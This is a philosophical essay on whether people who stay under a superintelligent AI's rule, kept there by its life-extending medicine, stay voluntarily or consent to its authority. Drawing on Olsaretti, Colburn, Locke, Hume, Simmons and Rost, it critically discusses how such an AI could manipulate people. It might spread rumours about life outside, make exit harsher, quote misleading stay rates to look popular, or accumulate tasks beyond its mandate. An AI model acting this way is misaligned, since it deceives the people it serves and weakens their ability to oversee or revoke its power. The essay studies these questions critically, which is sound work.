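Suppose three neighbours have the same illness, which only the AI can control, and each would die within a year of leaving. The first hates the AI's rule and stays only to survive. The second thinks the AI governs well and would stay even if hospitals outside could treat her. The third has friends and work where she lives, and has never thought about moving. Leaving would kill all three, but on Olsaretti's definition only the first stays non-voluntarily, because only she stays for lack of an acceptable alternative. Bornschein makes the same point about a worker who would starve without his job but would keep it even if he had other good options.

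So people may stay willingly even when leaving would bring great hardship. But that hardship makes unwilling stayers difficult to detect, because all three neighbours behave the same way. The AI could ask people whether they would stay if life outside were decent, but some would guess wrongly and others might not want to give their ruler an unwelcome answer.

Many people will have mixed motives for staying. Colburn proposes that a choice is non-voluntary only if the person makes it solely because the alternatives are unacceptable. By this test, a woman who stays both to survive and because she believes the AI rules justly is staying voluntarily, provided that her belief alone would have been enough to make her stay.

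That seems too generous if her belief developed because she could not leave. In *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions* (2013), Colburn discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. He thinks autonomy requires independent values, and that a person's values are not independent if she would give them up on learning how she came to hold them. Wendy might love Wired City only because she grew up behind its fence, and might stop loving it if she realized this. In that case her love would not be independent, and her contentment would be weaker evidence in the city's favour. After two centuries under an AI, it could be difficult for anyone to rule this out.

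False beliefs about the alternatives can also affect whether a choice is voluntary. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her. The gun is empty, so she could safely refuse, but she doesn't know this and does not act voluntarily. Another manager, Grace, later faces the same robber. She has heard about Hilda and assumes the gun is empty, but opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded. Grace has no acceptable alternative but still acts voluntarily, because the danger is not her reason for opening the safe. In a reply to Colburn, Olsaretti (2008) accepted his point about beliefs.

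A stayer who wrongly believes that leavers starve is in Hilda's position. The AI could therefore make staying less voluntary by letting a rumour spread, even if nothing outside changed. Colburn concludes that people need good information about their options as well as good options. This is a reason to let stayers visit the leavers and hear from them directly, so that the AI is not their only source. Sometimes the news will be bad, and someone who had assumed she could leave at any time may learn that she would not survive it.

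### What makes life outside acceptable

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options. He illustrates this with two people who lack one. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend his life there. He has enough food, but he can choose only when to eat, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her choices are momentous, but they are all about staying alive. Raz thinks people need both large and small decisions, and enough variety among them to pursue different kinds of life.

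On this view, a leaver who can farm, marry, study and change careers has an adequate range of options, even without rejuvenation treatment. A leaver who spends her days hiding from autonomous weapons is in a position close to that of the Hounded Woman. Stayers could also lack adequate options. If the AI settled every large question and left people only trivial choices, such as pizza toppings, they would resemble the Man in the Pit.

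Olsaretti judges options by their effect on well-being, and suggests that an option is unacceptable if choosing it threatens a basic need, such as food or shelter. She denies that an option is unacceptable whenever the person thinks it is. Colburn agrees, and gives the example of a party guest who regards champagne as the only acceptable drink. If the guest's own standard determined which drinks were acceptable, he would drink champagne non-voluntarily and could not be responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a man cannot show that he is staying non-voluntarily just by saying that he considers any life shorter than a thousand years unbearable.

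An objective standard has a drawback here, because people who want to leave often disagree with their neighbours about what makes a life good. Colburn's later paper partly addresses this by suggesting that we measure how much autonomy a person would lose by taking an option. This would take account of her perspective without making her opinion decisive. A devout woman whose faith requires a community of believers could then have no acceptable life in an outside settlement that lacked one, even if it met her material needs.

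Colburn also narrows the standard so that only serious harm to a person's own well-being can make her choice non-voluntary. He wants to avoid the odd conclusion that a swimmer acts non-voluntarily, and deserves no praise, when he rescues a drowning baby because he feels he has no morally acceptable alternative. Colburn does include harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as her own, so a man who stays because his wife would die without the AI's medicine may well be staying non-voluntarily.

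This restriction means that a choice can count as voluntary even if the person rejected the only safe alternative because she thought it was wrong. Colburn discusses Carlos, who takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides because he would otherwise starve. If Carlos could instead grow coca for the drug trade in safe conditions, but refuses because he thinks that is wrong, Colburn says he takes the pesticide job voluntarily, though other people may still have good reasons to improve his working conditions. Now suppose the only comfortable settlement outside the AI's rule keeps slaves. By Colburn's standard, someone who stays because she refuses to live there is staying voluntarily. This seems wrong, particularly if the AI decides which settlements can exist, because it could then make staying count as voluntary by allowing one comfortable but immoral settlement.

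### Is eighty years enough?

A healthy woman who leaves at thirty and dies at eighty lives about as long as people in rich countries now expect to. Her neighbours who stay may live for 1,400 years on Bostrom's figures. Colburn thinks we must judge each option on its own merits, and that an option does not become unacceptable because another is so good that it would be irrational to turn it down. By this standard, her neighbours' longer lives do not make her fifty remaining years unacceptable. If she stayed, she would be staying voluntarily, even if it would be foolish to leave.

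A good reason to judge options this way is that a large enough benefit could otherwise make every alternative unacceptable. A woman with a decent job could then not voluntarily accept a superb offer, and people could disown any agreement by showing how much they had gained from it.

But this still leaves open how good a life must be to count as acceptable, and people's views about that have changed. Before antibiotics, many people died young from infected wounds, and those around them saw this as ordinary bad luck. Few people today would call an option acceptable if it meant dying of a scratch at thirty. Perhaps the standard rises as medicine improves, in which case a life of eighty years could eventually fall below it. Or perhaps such a death was never acceptable, and people put up with it because they had to. If so, we may be putting up with death at eighty for the same reason. Either way,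 the fact that people have always lived about eighty years or less does not show that a life of that length is acceptable.

One possible test of whether a person stays freely is what they would face in the first few years after leaving. Surviving those years is a basic need if anything is, but it is much harder to believe that anyone needs to live past 800 in the same sense. A healthy woman of thirty probably has an acceptable alternative to staying if she would have food, ordinary medicine and reasonable safety outside, but a man of seventy-nine with a failing heart does not. It is unclear where to draw the line between such cases, and people who think death at any age is a catastrophe will not accept that there is a line.

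The design of the treatment also matters. If rejuvenation is lasting, a two-hundred-year-old stayer with the body of a young adult could leave and expect to live another fifty years or more. If her body would fail without a monthly dose, she is in Daisy's position, however healthy she feels. An AI with the goal of keeping people able to leave would choose the lasting treatment where it could.

A right to return would also make staying more voluntary, in addition to reducing the number of years a leaver can expect to lose. Colburn argues that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol because it would otherwise kill him stops voluntarily, because he only has to decide whether to have a drink today, and one more drink is unlikely to kill him. Similarly, a healthy leaver who may return whenever she likes only has to decide whether to spend another month outside, which will probably do her little harm.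 If departure is final, she incurs the whole loss in a single decision.

### The surgery puzzle

Wertheimer describes a patient with gangrene who will die unless a surgeon amputates her leg, an example that Gauthier discusses at length in *Just Bargains*. She signs the consent form because the alternative is unacceptable, so on Olsaretti's definition she does not choose voluntarily. But nobody thinks the surgeon commits battery by operating. Her consent is valid, meaning that it permits what would otherwise wrong her. If the patient's consent is valid despite her desperation, a desperate stayer's consent may be valid too.

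Wertheimer answers that consent fails because of something the other party does, not because of desperation alone. As Gauthier explains, a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves her no reasonable choice but to accept and leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer. In later work with Franklin Miller, Wertheimer held that coercion invalidates consent only when the proposer threatens to violate a person's rights, or to fail in an obligation to her, if she refuses. The surgeon does neither, since he did not cause the gangrene and will respect a refusal. By this test, an AI could obtain valid consent from a dying stayer if it did not cause her illness and does not owe her the cure.

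Gauthier accepts Wertheimer's definition for the sake of argument but thinks Wertheimer applies it too narrowly. Gauthier asks what each person would most prefer and why she cannot have it. The patient would most like to live and keep both legs, but the disease makes that impossible. In Feinberg's case, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's surgery if the mother has sex with him. She would most like her child to have the surgery without that condition. She cannot have this because of the surgery's price and the state's refusal to pay, both of which people could change.

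A stayer who objects to the AI's rule would most like to have the medicine without the rule. If the AI could supply it that way, the obstacle is the AI's own decision, and her position is more like the mother's than the patient's. Wertheimer would still not be satisfied unless the stayer also had a right to the medicine, but the AI cannot defend itself simply by comparing itself to a surgeon.

Gauthier also asks what would happen if we forbade the proposal. Forbidding surgeons to propose amputation would help no patient, but forbidding employers to demand sex in return for a job helps applicants, because employers still need workers and will make fairer offers. The effect is harder to predict if a governing AI's makers forbid it to make medicine conditional on obedience. The AI might not need anything from the people it treats, so it could stop treating them. But an AI that acted for humanity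 would have every reason to keep treating them, so patients would lose nothing from the prohibition.

An example from the philosopher Gordon Barnes, reported by Bornschein, is closer to the AI's situation. You are lost in a desert and meet someone who knows the way out. He offers to let you follow him. You have no alternative, but he does you no injustice. Olsaretti replies with a version in which he will lead you out only if you sign a contract to work for him at subsistence wages for ten years. She argues that he then deliberately contributes to forcing your choice, because he has set terms that you would accept only out of desperation. Bornschein doubts this, since the guide did not get you lost. However, Olsaretti need not claim that he did, because he is still responsible for demanding ten years of work. Similarly, an AI that offers medicine only to those who accept its rule chose that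 condition, even though it did not make people mortal.

### Treatment in exchange for release

Philosophers have tested these ideas on proposals to release sex offenders from prison earlier if they agree to take drugs that suppress their sex drive. In *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, Jonathan Pugh describes the debate about whether a prisoner can validly consent to this. Early critics argued that he cannot, because a long sentence is so bad that he has no free choice. Pugh points out that this reasoning would also invalidate the consent of severely ill patients, whose alternatives to treatment are often worse than prison.

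A disease restricts the patient's options, whereas other people have deliberately restricted the prisoner's. Wertheimer and Miller do not think this difference invalidates the prisoner's consent. They argue that if the state may justly imprison him for his crime, it violates none of his rights by keeping him in prison when he refuses the drug, so his consent is valid. John McMillan disagrees with them about whether offers can coerce, but he also thinks the prisoner's consent can be valid.

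Olsaretti objects to defining voluntariness in terms of rights because a justly imprisoned man is still not in prison voluntarily. The justice of his sentence might explain why the state may hold him, but it doesn't make his confinement voluntary. Similarly, if the AI is justified in forbidding leavers to build a superintelligence, that may mean the ban does not invalidate a stayer's consent, but it doesn't show that she stays voluntarily.

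The comparison with prisoners also gives the AI less support than it may seem to. Wertheimer and Miller's argument relies on the prisoner having committed a crime for which the state may restrict his options, and leavers have committed no such crime. The AI could defend a ban on dangerous research by citing the risk to others, but that risk would not justify leaving people in a bad position for any other purpose. If the AI made life outside harsher so that more people would accept its rule, it would be like a judge who lengthened sentences to make the drug more attractive.

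A rule from Feinberg fits most of these cases. According to Pugh, Feinberg thought that consent is almost always invalid if the proposer deliberately created the vulnerability he exploits, but often valid if the proposer found the person already vulnerable. On this view, an AI that finds people dying of old age is much more likely to get valid consent than one that has destroyed the hospitals outside.

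### What follows if people stay non-voluntarily

A desperate patient's consent can permit a surgeon to operate without making the patient responsible for everything that follows. Colburn argues that when someone acts because she has no acceptable alternative, it is wrong to insist that she bear the consequences without help or compensation. If someone stays under an AI's rule for this reason and later complains about how it rules, telling her that she chose to live there would be a poor reply.

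It also matters how much a person has bound herself to do. Bornschein considers a worker who takes a hazardous job to avoid starving but may quit at any time. He thinks the worker's desperation does less to make this arrangement unjust than it would under a long contract, because the worker has no enforceable duty to continue. He also warns that refusing to enforce agreements made out of desperation would make it much harder for the very poor to escape poverty, and notes that moneylenders charge poor borrowers high interest where contracts are hard to enforce. Dying patients would also suffer if their promises could not bind them, since some treatments might require a promise to stay in isolation while infectious. A sensible rule would enforce the limited commitments that desperate people need to make, but not a promise of lifelong obedience.

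Even if people stay non-voluntarily, it does not follow that anyone should make them leave. Colburn considers a similar problem with assisted dying, arguing that most people who now decide to die do so because pain, dependency or distress leaves them no acceptable alternative, so their decisions are non-voluntary. But he does not want to forbid assisted dying on this ground, because that would take away what control these people have. He wants institutions to improve their other options.

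In a later paper, *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying*, Colburn argues that legal assisted dying could also benefit people who do not want to die, because having the option can allow them to go on living voluntarily, where before they had no choice. The same reasoning applies to a right to leave. If life outside were good enough, people who never thought of leaving could be staying by choice, so an acceptable exit would be worth having even if almost nobody used it.

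### Do very large benefits distort judgment?

Someone who stays might have an acceptable alternative and still choose badly, because the prospect of living for centuries stops her from thinking clearly about the AI's rule. Ethics committees similarly worry that paying people to join medical research can make them less sensitive to the risks, and they call a payment that does this an undue inducement.

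In *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021) tested how payment affects enrolment by adding randomized experiments to two real clinical trials, one comparing ways to help people with depression stop smoking and the other studying a walking programme for hospital patients. They randomly assigned 654 people in the smoking trial and 642 in the walking trial to be offered different payments for taking part, including no payment. In the smoking trial, 22 percent of those offered nothing agreed to join, compared with 36 percent at the next payment level, Physician's Weekly reported. Payment had no clear effect on enrolment in the walking trial.

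To look for undue inducement, the researchers asked people to rate how risky the research was on a ten-point scale. People who think a study is riskier should be less willing to join it. If money makes people overlook risk, this gap in willingness should shrink as the payment rises. The researchers found no evidence of this in either trial, or that larger payments disproportionately attracted poorer people.

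These results are mildly reassuring about human judgment, but in an interview with The Hospitalist, Halpern limited them to "moderate incentives in low-risk trials". Accepting an AI's rule for centuries is not clearly low-risk, and the incentive is not moderate. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, however, found that incentives did change behaviour in the ways that critics predict. The paper explains this with a model in which gathering information takes effort, so people who expect a large reward may investigate an offer differently without being irrational. It argues that the results do not justify limits on payment.

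The smoking trial also suggests a way to study why people stay. At the higher payment, about 14 more people in every hundred joined than would have joined without payment. Random assignment made it possible to estimate roughly how many people joined because of the money, though not which ones. An AI could similarly offer better exit terms to a random sample of stayers and count how many left. This would not measure voluntariness exactly, because a person might accept an attractive offer to leave even if her life under the AI was acceptable. But if large numbers left as soon as they could expect to survive outside, it would be hard to argue that they had stayed because they liked the AI's rule.

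Someone can also judge the risks accurately and still find a payment impossible to refuse. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, argue that others in the debate have neglected this problem. They accept that payments do not seem to distort how people see risk, and cite evidence that large payments can make people more cautious. They worry instead about a person who distrusts the researchers and does not want to take part, but enrols because she cannot turn down the money. They think this undermines voluntariness however safe the trial is, and tentatively suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros.

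This goes further than Olsaretti, since the person may have an acceptable life without the payment. It would also have strange results for a governing AI, because capping the AI's benefits to protect stayers would let them die sooner, while capping incentives to protect research volunteers just takes away a bonus. If the benefits are too good to refuse, making them less conditional on staying is much better than making them smaller.

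Al and colleagues suggest that a person's decision is not really her own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it, and that high rates of regret and dropout could be signs of this. Regret would be worth measuring among stayers. Dropout would be a weaker sign, because a stayer who withdraws may lose most of her ordinary life, whereas a research volunteer who withdraws returns to hers.

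### Informed consent and changing one's mind

People already have trouble refusing much weaker AI systems. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (Data & Society, 2026), the ethicist Odia Kane takes informed consent in medical research as a model. Participants should learn what a study is for, what will happen to them and their data, and what the risks are, and in nearly all studies they may withdraw at any time. She argues that AI makes informed consent harder even for careful researchers, because they often cannot explain how a system reaches a conclusion, such as a prediction about someone's mental health based on their phone use.

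Kane thinks the usual ways of opting out of data collection rest on "false or incongruent choices". A person can turn off location tracking in one app while another keeps recording where she goes. She can give up her smartphone, but she may then lose touch with her community. Kane also sees room for resistance, such as phone-free gatherings and the campaign by Californian rideshare drivers against self-driving cars. Her essay is an argument, not a study, and it is about products that do not govern anyone.

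Her model of consent would be difficult for a governing AI to satisfy. Under CEV, a person's present self might not understand some of what the AI did in her name. She could agree to the procedure but not to its particular decisions, much as a patient agrees to an operation whose details she cannot follow. But a patient can ask another surgeon, and the operation ends. Someone who accepts the AI's rule at thirty would be agreeing on behalf of the person she will be at six hundred, who will know far more about what that rule is like. It would be reasonable to ask her again periodically, and her later answers would mean more if she could still survive outside.

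## Does staying give the AI authority to govern?

A woman may gladly accept the AI's rejuvenation treatment, even though she has good alternatives, and still not have agreed to its rule. If the AI governs her, it also decides things like what she may build and what happens if she disobeys, for as long as she stays. To show that the AI has authority over her, its supporters need to show that she agreed to be ruled or that her agreement isn't necessary.

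Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, describes consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere, as when you let a friend handle your finances. Consent in this sense is an act, not an attitude, so approving of a government doesn't authorize it, and someone who has authorized it remains bound even if she comes to loathe it.

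As Simmons notes in *Political Obligation and Authority*, people commonly suppose that some governments have authority, which is more than the ability to threaten and punish. A superintelligence would have that ability whether or not anyone had consented. Most people who stay would never sign anything, so the case for its authority is likely to rest on tacit consent, which is inferred from conduct such as remaining in a territory.

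### Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger

The classic statement of the idea that staying implies consent is in chapter 8 of Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that people are naturally free, and that only a person's own consent can subject him to a government. But he argued that anyone who owns or uses anything within a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as he does so. His examples include a man who inherits an estate, a lodger who stays a week, and a traveller on the highway.

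By this standard, everyone who stays has consented to the AI's rule, and so has anyone who crosses its land while leaving. But everyone who lives under a tyrant has also consented. Simmons points out that this sign of consent makes all governments legitimate, though Locke and others meant it to legitimize only some.

Locke's tacit consent also binds people less than the AI's supporters might want. A man who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another commonwealth, or start a new one on unoccupied land. Only an express promise, not just living quietly under a country's laws, makes him a member of it, and Locke thought such a promise binds for life unless the government dissolves or releases him. On his view, an AI that asked everyone to sign a declaration of membership would be asking them to give up the right to leave.

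Locke argued that land carries a duty of obedience because the first members of a commonwealth placed themselves and their land under its government, so later owners take the land on that condition. Nobody has done this for an AI, so a farmer who owned her fields before it arrived did not acquire them subject to its rule. Her government might transfer its authority to the AI, but then the AI's claim would depend on whether the government had a right to do that, and her staying on the farm would add little.

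Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so it is absurd to infer that they have chosen it. Many also have no free choice to leave, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compares the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by leaping into the sea and drowning. The man does not freely consent to the captain's command by staying on board.

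People alive when an AI takes power would be in much the same position as this passenger. Who made the sea dangerous matters a good deal to whether the passenger was coerced, but much less to whether staying aboard gives the captain authority over him. Even if the captain had no part in bringing the passenger aboard, he cannot cite the passenger's presence as proof that the passenger agreed to take orders.

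Hume allowed that a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its ruler and laws comes closer to consenting than other residents do. The equivalent would be someone who grows up in a decent settlement of leavers, learns what life under the AI is like, and then moves to where it governs. Her move would be much better evidence of consent than the fact that a lifelong resident never left.

### When silence counts as consent

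Simmons does think people sometimes consent by doing nothing. In his example, a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next one will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections and nobody speaks, so they have all agreed to come.

The directors' silence counts as consent because they know that this is an occasion for agreeing or objecting, they know how to object, and they have a reasonable period to do so and know when it ends. Objecting is also reasonably easy, and its consequences for them are not extremely detrimental. If the chairman had asked dissenters to object by cutting off an arm, their silence would not have counted as consent. Simmons says it also would not have counted if they could dissent only by resigning and forfeiting their company benefits.

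Most existing states never present staying as a choice. An AI could explain to every adult, in her own language, what staying would commit her to, and check that she had understood. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens claim to have offered something similar, since any Athenian who reached manhood and disliked the city could take his property and go. However, Hume's point about belief still applies. If an AI following CEV tells people that it is already carrying out humanity's will, they may reasonably conclude that their own answer makes no difference.

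Treating silence as consent requires a deadline for objecting, but a right to leave should not expire. If a stayer may object on any day of her life, her silence never settles whether she consents. A one-year deadline would settle it, but she would then lose the right to leave. A possible solution is to ask her again every ten years and let her leave at any time in between. Her silence would then authorize the AI to govern her only until the next time it asked.

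Objecting could be easy too. Simmons grants that a state could help poor people emigrate, and an AI could certainly pay for the journey. But he thinks emigration also brings losses that such help cannot prevent. Most people value home, family and friends above everything else, and cannot take them along. Losing them may be a disaster, "if only a small one", and he suspects that this is enough to prevent continued residence from ever counting as consent.

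In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) similarly argued that a right to emigrate does not make a government's authority freely accepted, because society and culture begin to shape people so early and the ties are normally so strong. Freedom of conscience makes a church's authority voluntary, since someone who loses her faith can stop attending and remain a citizen, but nobody can escape a government's authority without leaving its territory. Rawls thought people could still come to accept their society's principles freely by reflecting on them, though this is different from having agreed to them by not emigrating.

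His comparison suggests that how people leave could matter a lot. The AI's authority over those who don't object begins to resemble a church's if an objector can leave its jurisdiction while keeping her house, neighbours and job, but it resembles a state's if she must move to another continent. For someone born under the AI, its authority could be worse than an ordinary state's, because the AI might have helped shape nearly everything she grew up with.

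Even if an AI solved all these problems, the consequences of refusing would remain an issue. A healthy woman of thirty might have an acceptable life outside, so on Olsaretti's account she could be staying voluntarily. The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that a voluntary choice is enough for consent, provided that people know what staying means. He thought staying was still a choice even if emigrating would be unpleasant. Simmons doubts that this is enough, because staying could be voluntary without being a sign of consent. In his example, a director who resigns may live quite comfortably without her company benefits, but nobody can tell much from her silence if speaking up would have meant losing so much.

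A supporter of the AI could object that leavers only miss out on something people never used to have, which is no detriment. That may be right about whether anyone has wronged the leavers, but it doesn't make the silence of those who stay better evidence of consent. A woman who would lose centuries of life by objecting has a very strong reason to keep quiet, whether or not her grandparents had those centuries.

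Asking people to sign would not help. Simmons holds that tacit and express consent differ only in how people give them, and that both must be voluntary. If a person would lose the medicine by refusing to sign, her signature gives the AI no more authority than her silence does. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* similarly argues that people meet the necessary conditions for tacit consent only in unusual cases.

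Even an AI that met them all might later rule badly. Rawls argued in an earlier book, *A Theory of Justice*, that consent to clearly unjust institutions never binds, because such institutions are a kind of extortion. Simmons disagrees. He argues that a promise to a villain can bind, though not a promise to help with his villainy, and that a person can likewise bind herself to an unjust government that is not threatening her. Her duty to fight injustice may still outweigh that obligation. If Simmons is right, there is another reason for consent to expire, since someone who stayed could otherwise spend centuries weighing a promise she made at twenty against her duty to fight injustice.

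### Wanting to stay

Puryear (2019) thinks the conditions for consent are less strict. In *Consent by Residence*, he argues that most adults in liberal democracies have consented to their government's lawful actions by living there. His first point is that people can consent without intending to. At a port terminal in Barbados, he saw a notice that anyone who entered consented to a search. He went in to see Bridgetown, without intending to agree to anything, but he could hardly have complained if the guards had searched him.

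People also don't have to know that they are consenting, as long as they could reasonably be expected to know. Puryear thinks they could, because most educated adults understand that they submit to a foreign country's laws by visiting it, and they can easily infer that the same holds for remaining at home.

Puryear borrows an example from Locke to consider whether people stay freely. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He cannot leave, but he stays willingly because he is enjoying the company. Puryear concludes that people stay in a country involuntarily only if they stay just because they can't leave, and he guesses that this is true of less than ten percent of people in the United States. He contrasts the rest with the philosopher Michael Otsuka's example of a woman who climbs a tree to escape a flood. She is in the tree only because drowning would be worse,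 whereas Puryear thinks most Americans find living in America attractive in itself.

By this standard, a large majority of stayers would probably consent to the AI's rule. They would know the terms, and most would enjoy their long lives. Puryear would exclude anyone who stays only to avoid dying outside or who wants to stay because of brainwashing. He thinks ordinary patriotic schooling doesn't undermine consent, because it doesn't bypass a person's reason. We could be less confident that schooling leaves reason intact if a superintelligence ran the schools.

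A larger problem is that someone can want to live in a place without accepting whoever rules it. Puryear recognizes this in a footnote, saying he claims only that residents willingly remain, not that they willingly accept the state's authority. The man in the locked room may be delighted with his companion, but that doesn't give the person who locked the door a right to order him around.

Puryear could answer that staying counts as agreement when the terms are clearly announced. In another of his examples, a host tells his guests that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to help pay for the cleaning, and a guest who loses track of time still owes the money. But the host owns the house, and the port authority controls the terminal, so both already have the right to set conditions there. A stranger who walks into your kitchen and announces that anyone who stays agrees to obey him gains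 no authority over you if you carry on cooking. The dispute is over whether an AI is more like the host or the stranger, and an announcement can't settle that. Existing states have a version of the same problem, but most have governed their land for a long time, and some can give an account like Locke's of how they came to govern it.

### Changing what lies outside

Some defenders of consent theory accept that staying isn't enough to show consent under present conditions, so they propose giving people more alternatives. In his 1987 book *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation*, the philosopher Harry Beran proposed that a state should let a region secede when most of its people want to, and should set aside a territory for dissenters who refuse to belong to any state. Anyone who stayed would then have turned down several real ways to avoid being governed by that state.

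A governing AI would therefore have to give up some land completely and release any region that voted to leave. Secession has a large advantage over emigration, because people keep their homes and neighbours. But it helps only objectors who live near one another. If four in ten people object and are spread evenly across the country, they will not have a majority in any town. Where a region does secede, some residents will want to remain under the AI, and they will come under a new government they did not choose.

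The dissenters' territory has other problems. Many people who object to an AI's rule would be happy with a human government, so they would need to be able to form states there. A more serious problem is that the territory gives them somewhere to live but no medicine, so a man with a failing heart has almost as much reason to stay under the AI's rule as he would without the territory.

He would also not be entirely free of the AI, which would presumably still forbid him to build another superintelligence. The philosopher Sharp distinguishes the right to emigrate, a claim to physically leave a state's territory, from a right to shed one's political obligations. Hume similarly observed that settlers who sail to an uninhabited region dreaming of freedom find that their prince still calls them his subjects. The ban might be justified, but its authority over the dissenters can't come from their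 consent, since they left to withhold it.

In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Otsuka argues that people can bind themselves by choosing to live in a society if each of them first has a fair share of the world's resources, roughly one that would let her do as well for herself as others could with theirs. If other people own everything she needs to live, she has to accept their terms. Having her own share lets her live independently or join a different group, which makes it much more plausible that she consents to a society by living in it.

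This would partly answer the objection about the stranger in the kitchen. A person with a fair share has property of her own, so if she puts it under the AI's rule, she does what the first members of Locke's commonwealth did when they put their property under its rule.

Stayers could also give leavers a fair share of natural resources and barely notice the loss. A million leavers out of eight billion people would be due one part in 8,000, which for land is about 18,600 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Wales. But the leavers would still age at the usual rate, because a share of natural resources would not include rejuvenation treatments.

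Otsuka could say that the share must be large enough for leavers to do as well as stayers. They would then need centuries of healthy life, which only the AI can supply. The AI would have to provide this care without governing them, or compensate them with something equally valuable, if anything is. So his condition requires the AI to give leavers very little if it covers only natural resources, but nearly everything the AI has if it covers what people can do with those resources. Either way, leavers would still be without the friends who stayed behind.

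### What the number of stayers shows

A more modest argument treats staying as evidence of consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. Someone who stays but publicly rejects the AI's rule would presumably rebut it in her own case. For everyone else, the presumption depends on how strongly staying indicates consent, which varies greatly with how much they would lose by leaving.

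Suppose 600 of 1,000 people endorse the AI's rule and 400 object to it. Everyone who endorses it stays. If leaving is easy, 350 of the objectors leave, but if leaving would ruin them, only 4 do.

| | Leaving is cheap | Leaving is ruinous |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors who leave | 350 | 4 |
| People who stay | 650 | 996 |
| Share of the population that stays | 65% | 99.6% |
| Share of stayers who endorse the AI's rule | 92% | 60% |

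When leaving is ruinous, 60 percent of stayers endorse the AI's rule, the same share as before anyone chose, so staying is almost no evidence of endorsement. When leaving is easy, everyone who endorses the rule stays, but only one objector in eight does. The odds that a given stayer endorses the rule therefore rise from 3:2 before the choice to 12:1 after it.

An AI that wanted to look popular would be tempted to quote the row in which 99.6 percent of people stayed rather than the one in which 65 percent did, even though staying is nearly worthless as evidence in the 99.6 percent case. An outside observer who sees only 4 departures can't tell whether 4 people objected and left easily, or 400 objected and most were trapped.

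The 92 percent figure can also mislead. The same 600 people endorse the rule in both cases, so easier exit has not made anyone happier with it. The AI could get the same figure by expelling 350 critics. A high approval rate among those who stay is evidence about the choice to stay or leave only if the people who left wanted to go.

Endorsing the rule is also different from consenting to it. If people would lose little by leaving and Simmons's other conditions hold, the 50 objectors who stay have consented, just as a director who dislikes Tuesday meetings agrees to one by not objecting when it is proposed. But even the 600 who like the AI's rule have not consented merely by staying if leaving would ruin them. Simmons does allow people to confirm that they meant their silence as consent, so those 600 could do that, ideally when nothing they want depends on their answer.

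Staying could give the AI authority over some people and not others. Simmons mentions this kind of "partial legitimacy" in a footnote and says that, as far as he knows, the traditional consent theorists never tried it. It seems the natural result here, since each person can consent only for herself. A state in which neighbours had different obligations would be difficult to run, but an AI that can keep track of eight billion people's wishes might manage it.

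### Authority without consent

Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it so rare that government must also have some other foundation. His example of the ship suggests one. If a storm hits and the captain orders everyone to the pumps, the passenger ought to help, although he never agreed to be aboard. The AI may have this kind of authority when it forbids people to make plagues or build a hostile superintelligence. But the captain's authority over the passenger extends only as far as the danger does, and once the storm has passed, it doesn't cover the passenger's personal decisions, such as whom to marry.

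Benefits can also create obligations. Simmons discusses H. L. A. Hart's principle, now usually called fair play, that when people restrict their own liberty by following common rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. Stayers who are safe because their neighbours avoid dangerous research should therefore avoid it too. But on Hart's account they owe this to their neighbours, and the AI is at most an official who enforces it. The principle applies even less well to the medicine, which comes from the AI's inventions and not from anyone's restraint. A patient might owe the AI gratitude, as she might a surgeon, but she wouldn't therefore have to let it govern her.

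Raz based authority on benefit more directly. He held that an authority is legitimate if its directives help people do what they already have reason to do. People do not have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, thinks this is the most promising route for a governing AI, but doubts that people could judge the record of something so much more capable than they are. The AI would change the world so much that people could not easily tell how things would have gone without it, and it could anticipate and influence the measures they used to assess it. A society of leavers would offer only a poor comparison, because its lack of medicine would make it do worse however badly the AI governed.

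In a paper published in April 2026, Rost considers a fairly restrained arrangement in which a superintelligence has a limited task, such as monitoring existential risks or checking compliance with treaties. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or end its role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, but he still finds structural failures on four of six tests. Better institutions might fix two of them: the AI's tendency to acquire more tasks and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks the other two need new theory, because people could not understand the AI's reasons well enough to accept or reject them, and could not effectively contest its power even if the AI never abused it.

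Critics might say that standards designed for human democracies were bound to give this result. Rost replies that central banks and other existing bodies get mixed results on the same tests, so the tests do distinguish between institutions. This answers the objection, but his conclusion still depends heavily on his assumption that people could never follow the AI's reasoning, however well it explained itself. He accepts that if the only obstacle were a lack of tools for inspecting the AI, one of the two theoretical failures would become an engineering problem.

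He says little about consent. He mentions the view that developing superintelligence without humanity's consent is impermissible, and describes theories that treat a government as a trustee, whose authority comes from its duty to act in people's interests. People need not have chosen such a trustee, but they must be able to revoke its powers. An AI following CEV might fit that description better than any other, apart from the requirement that people can revoke its powers.

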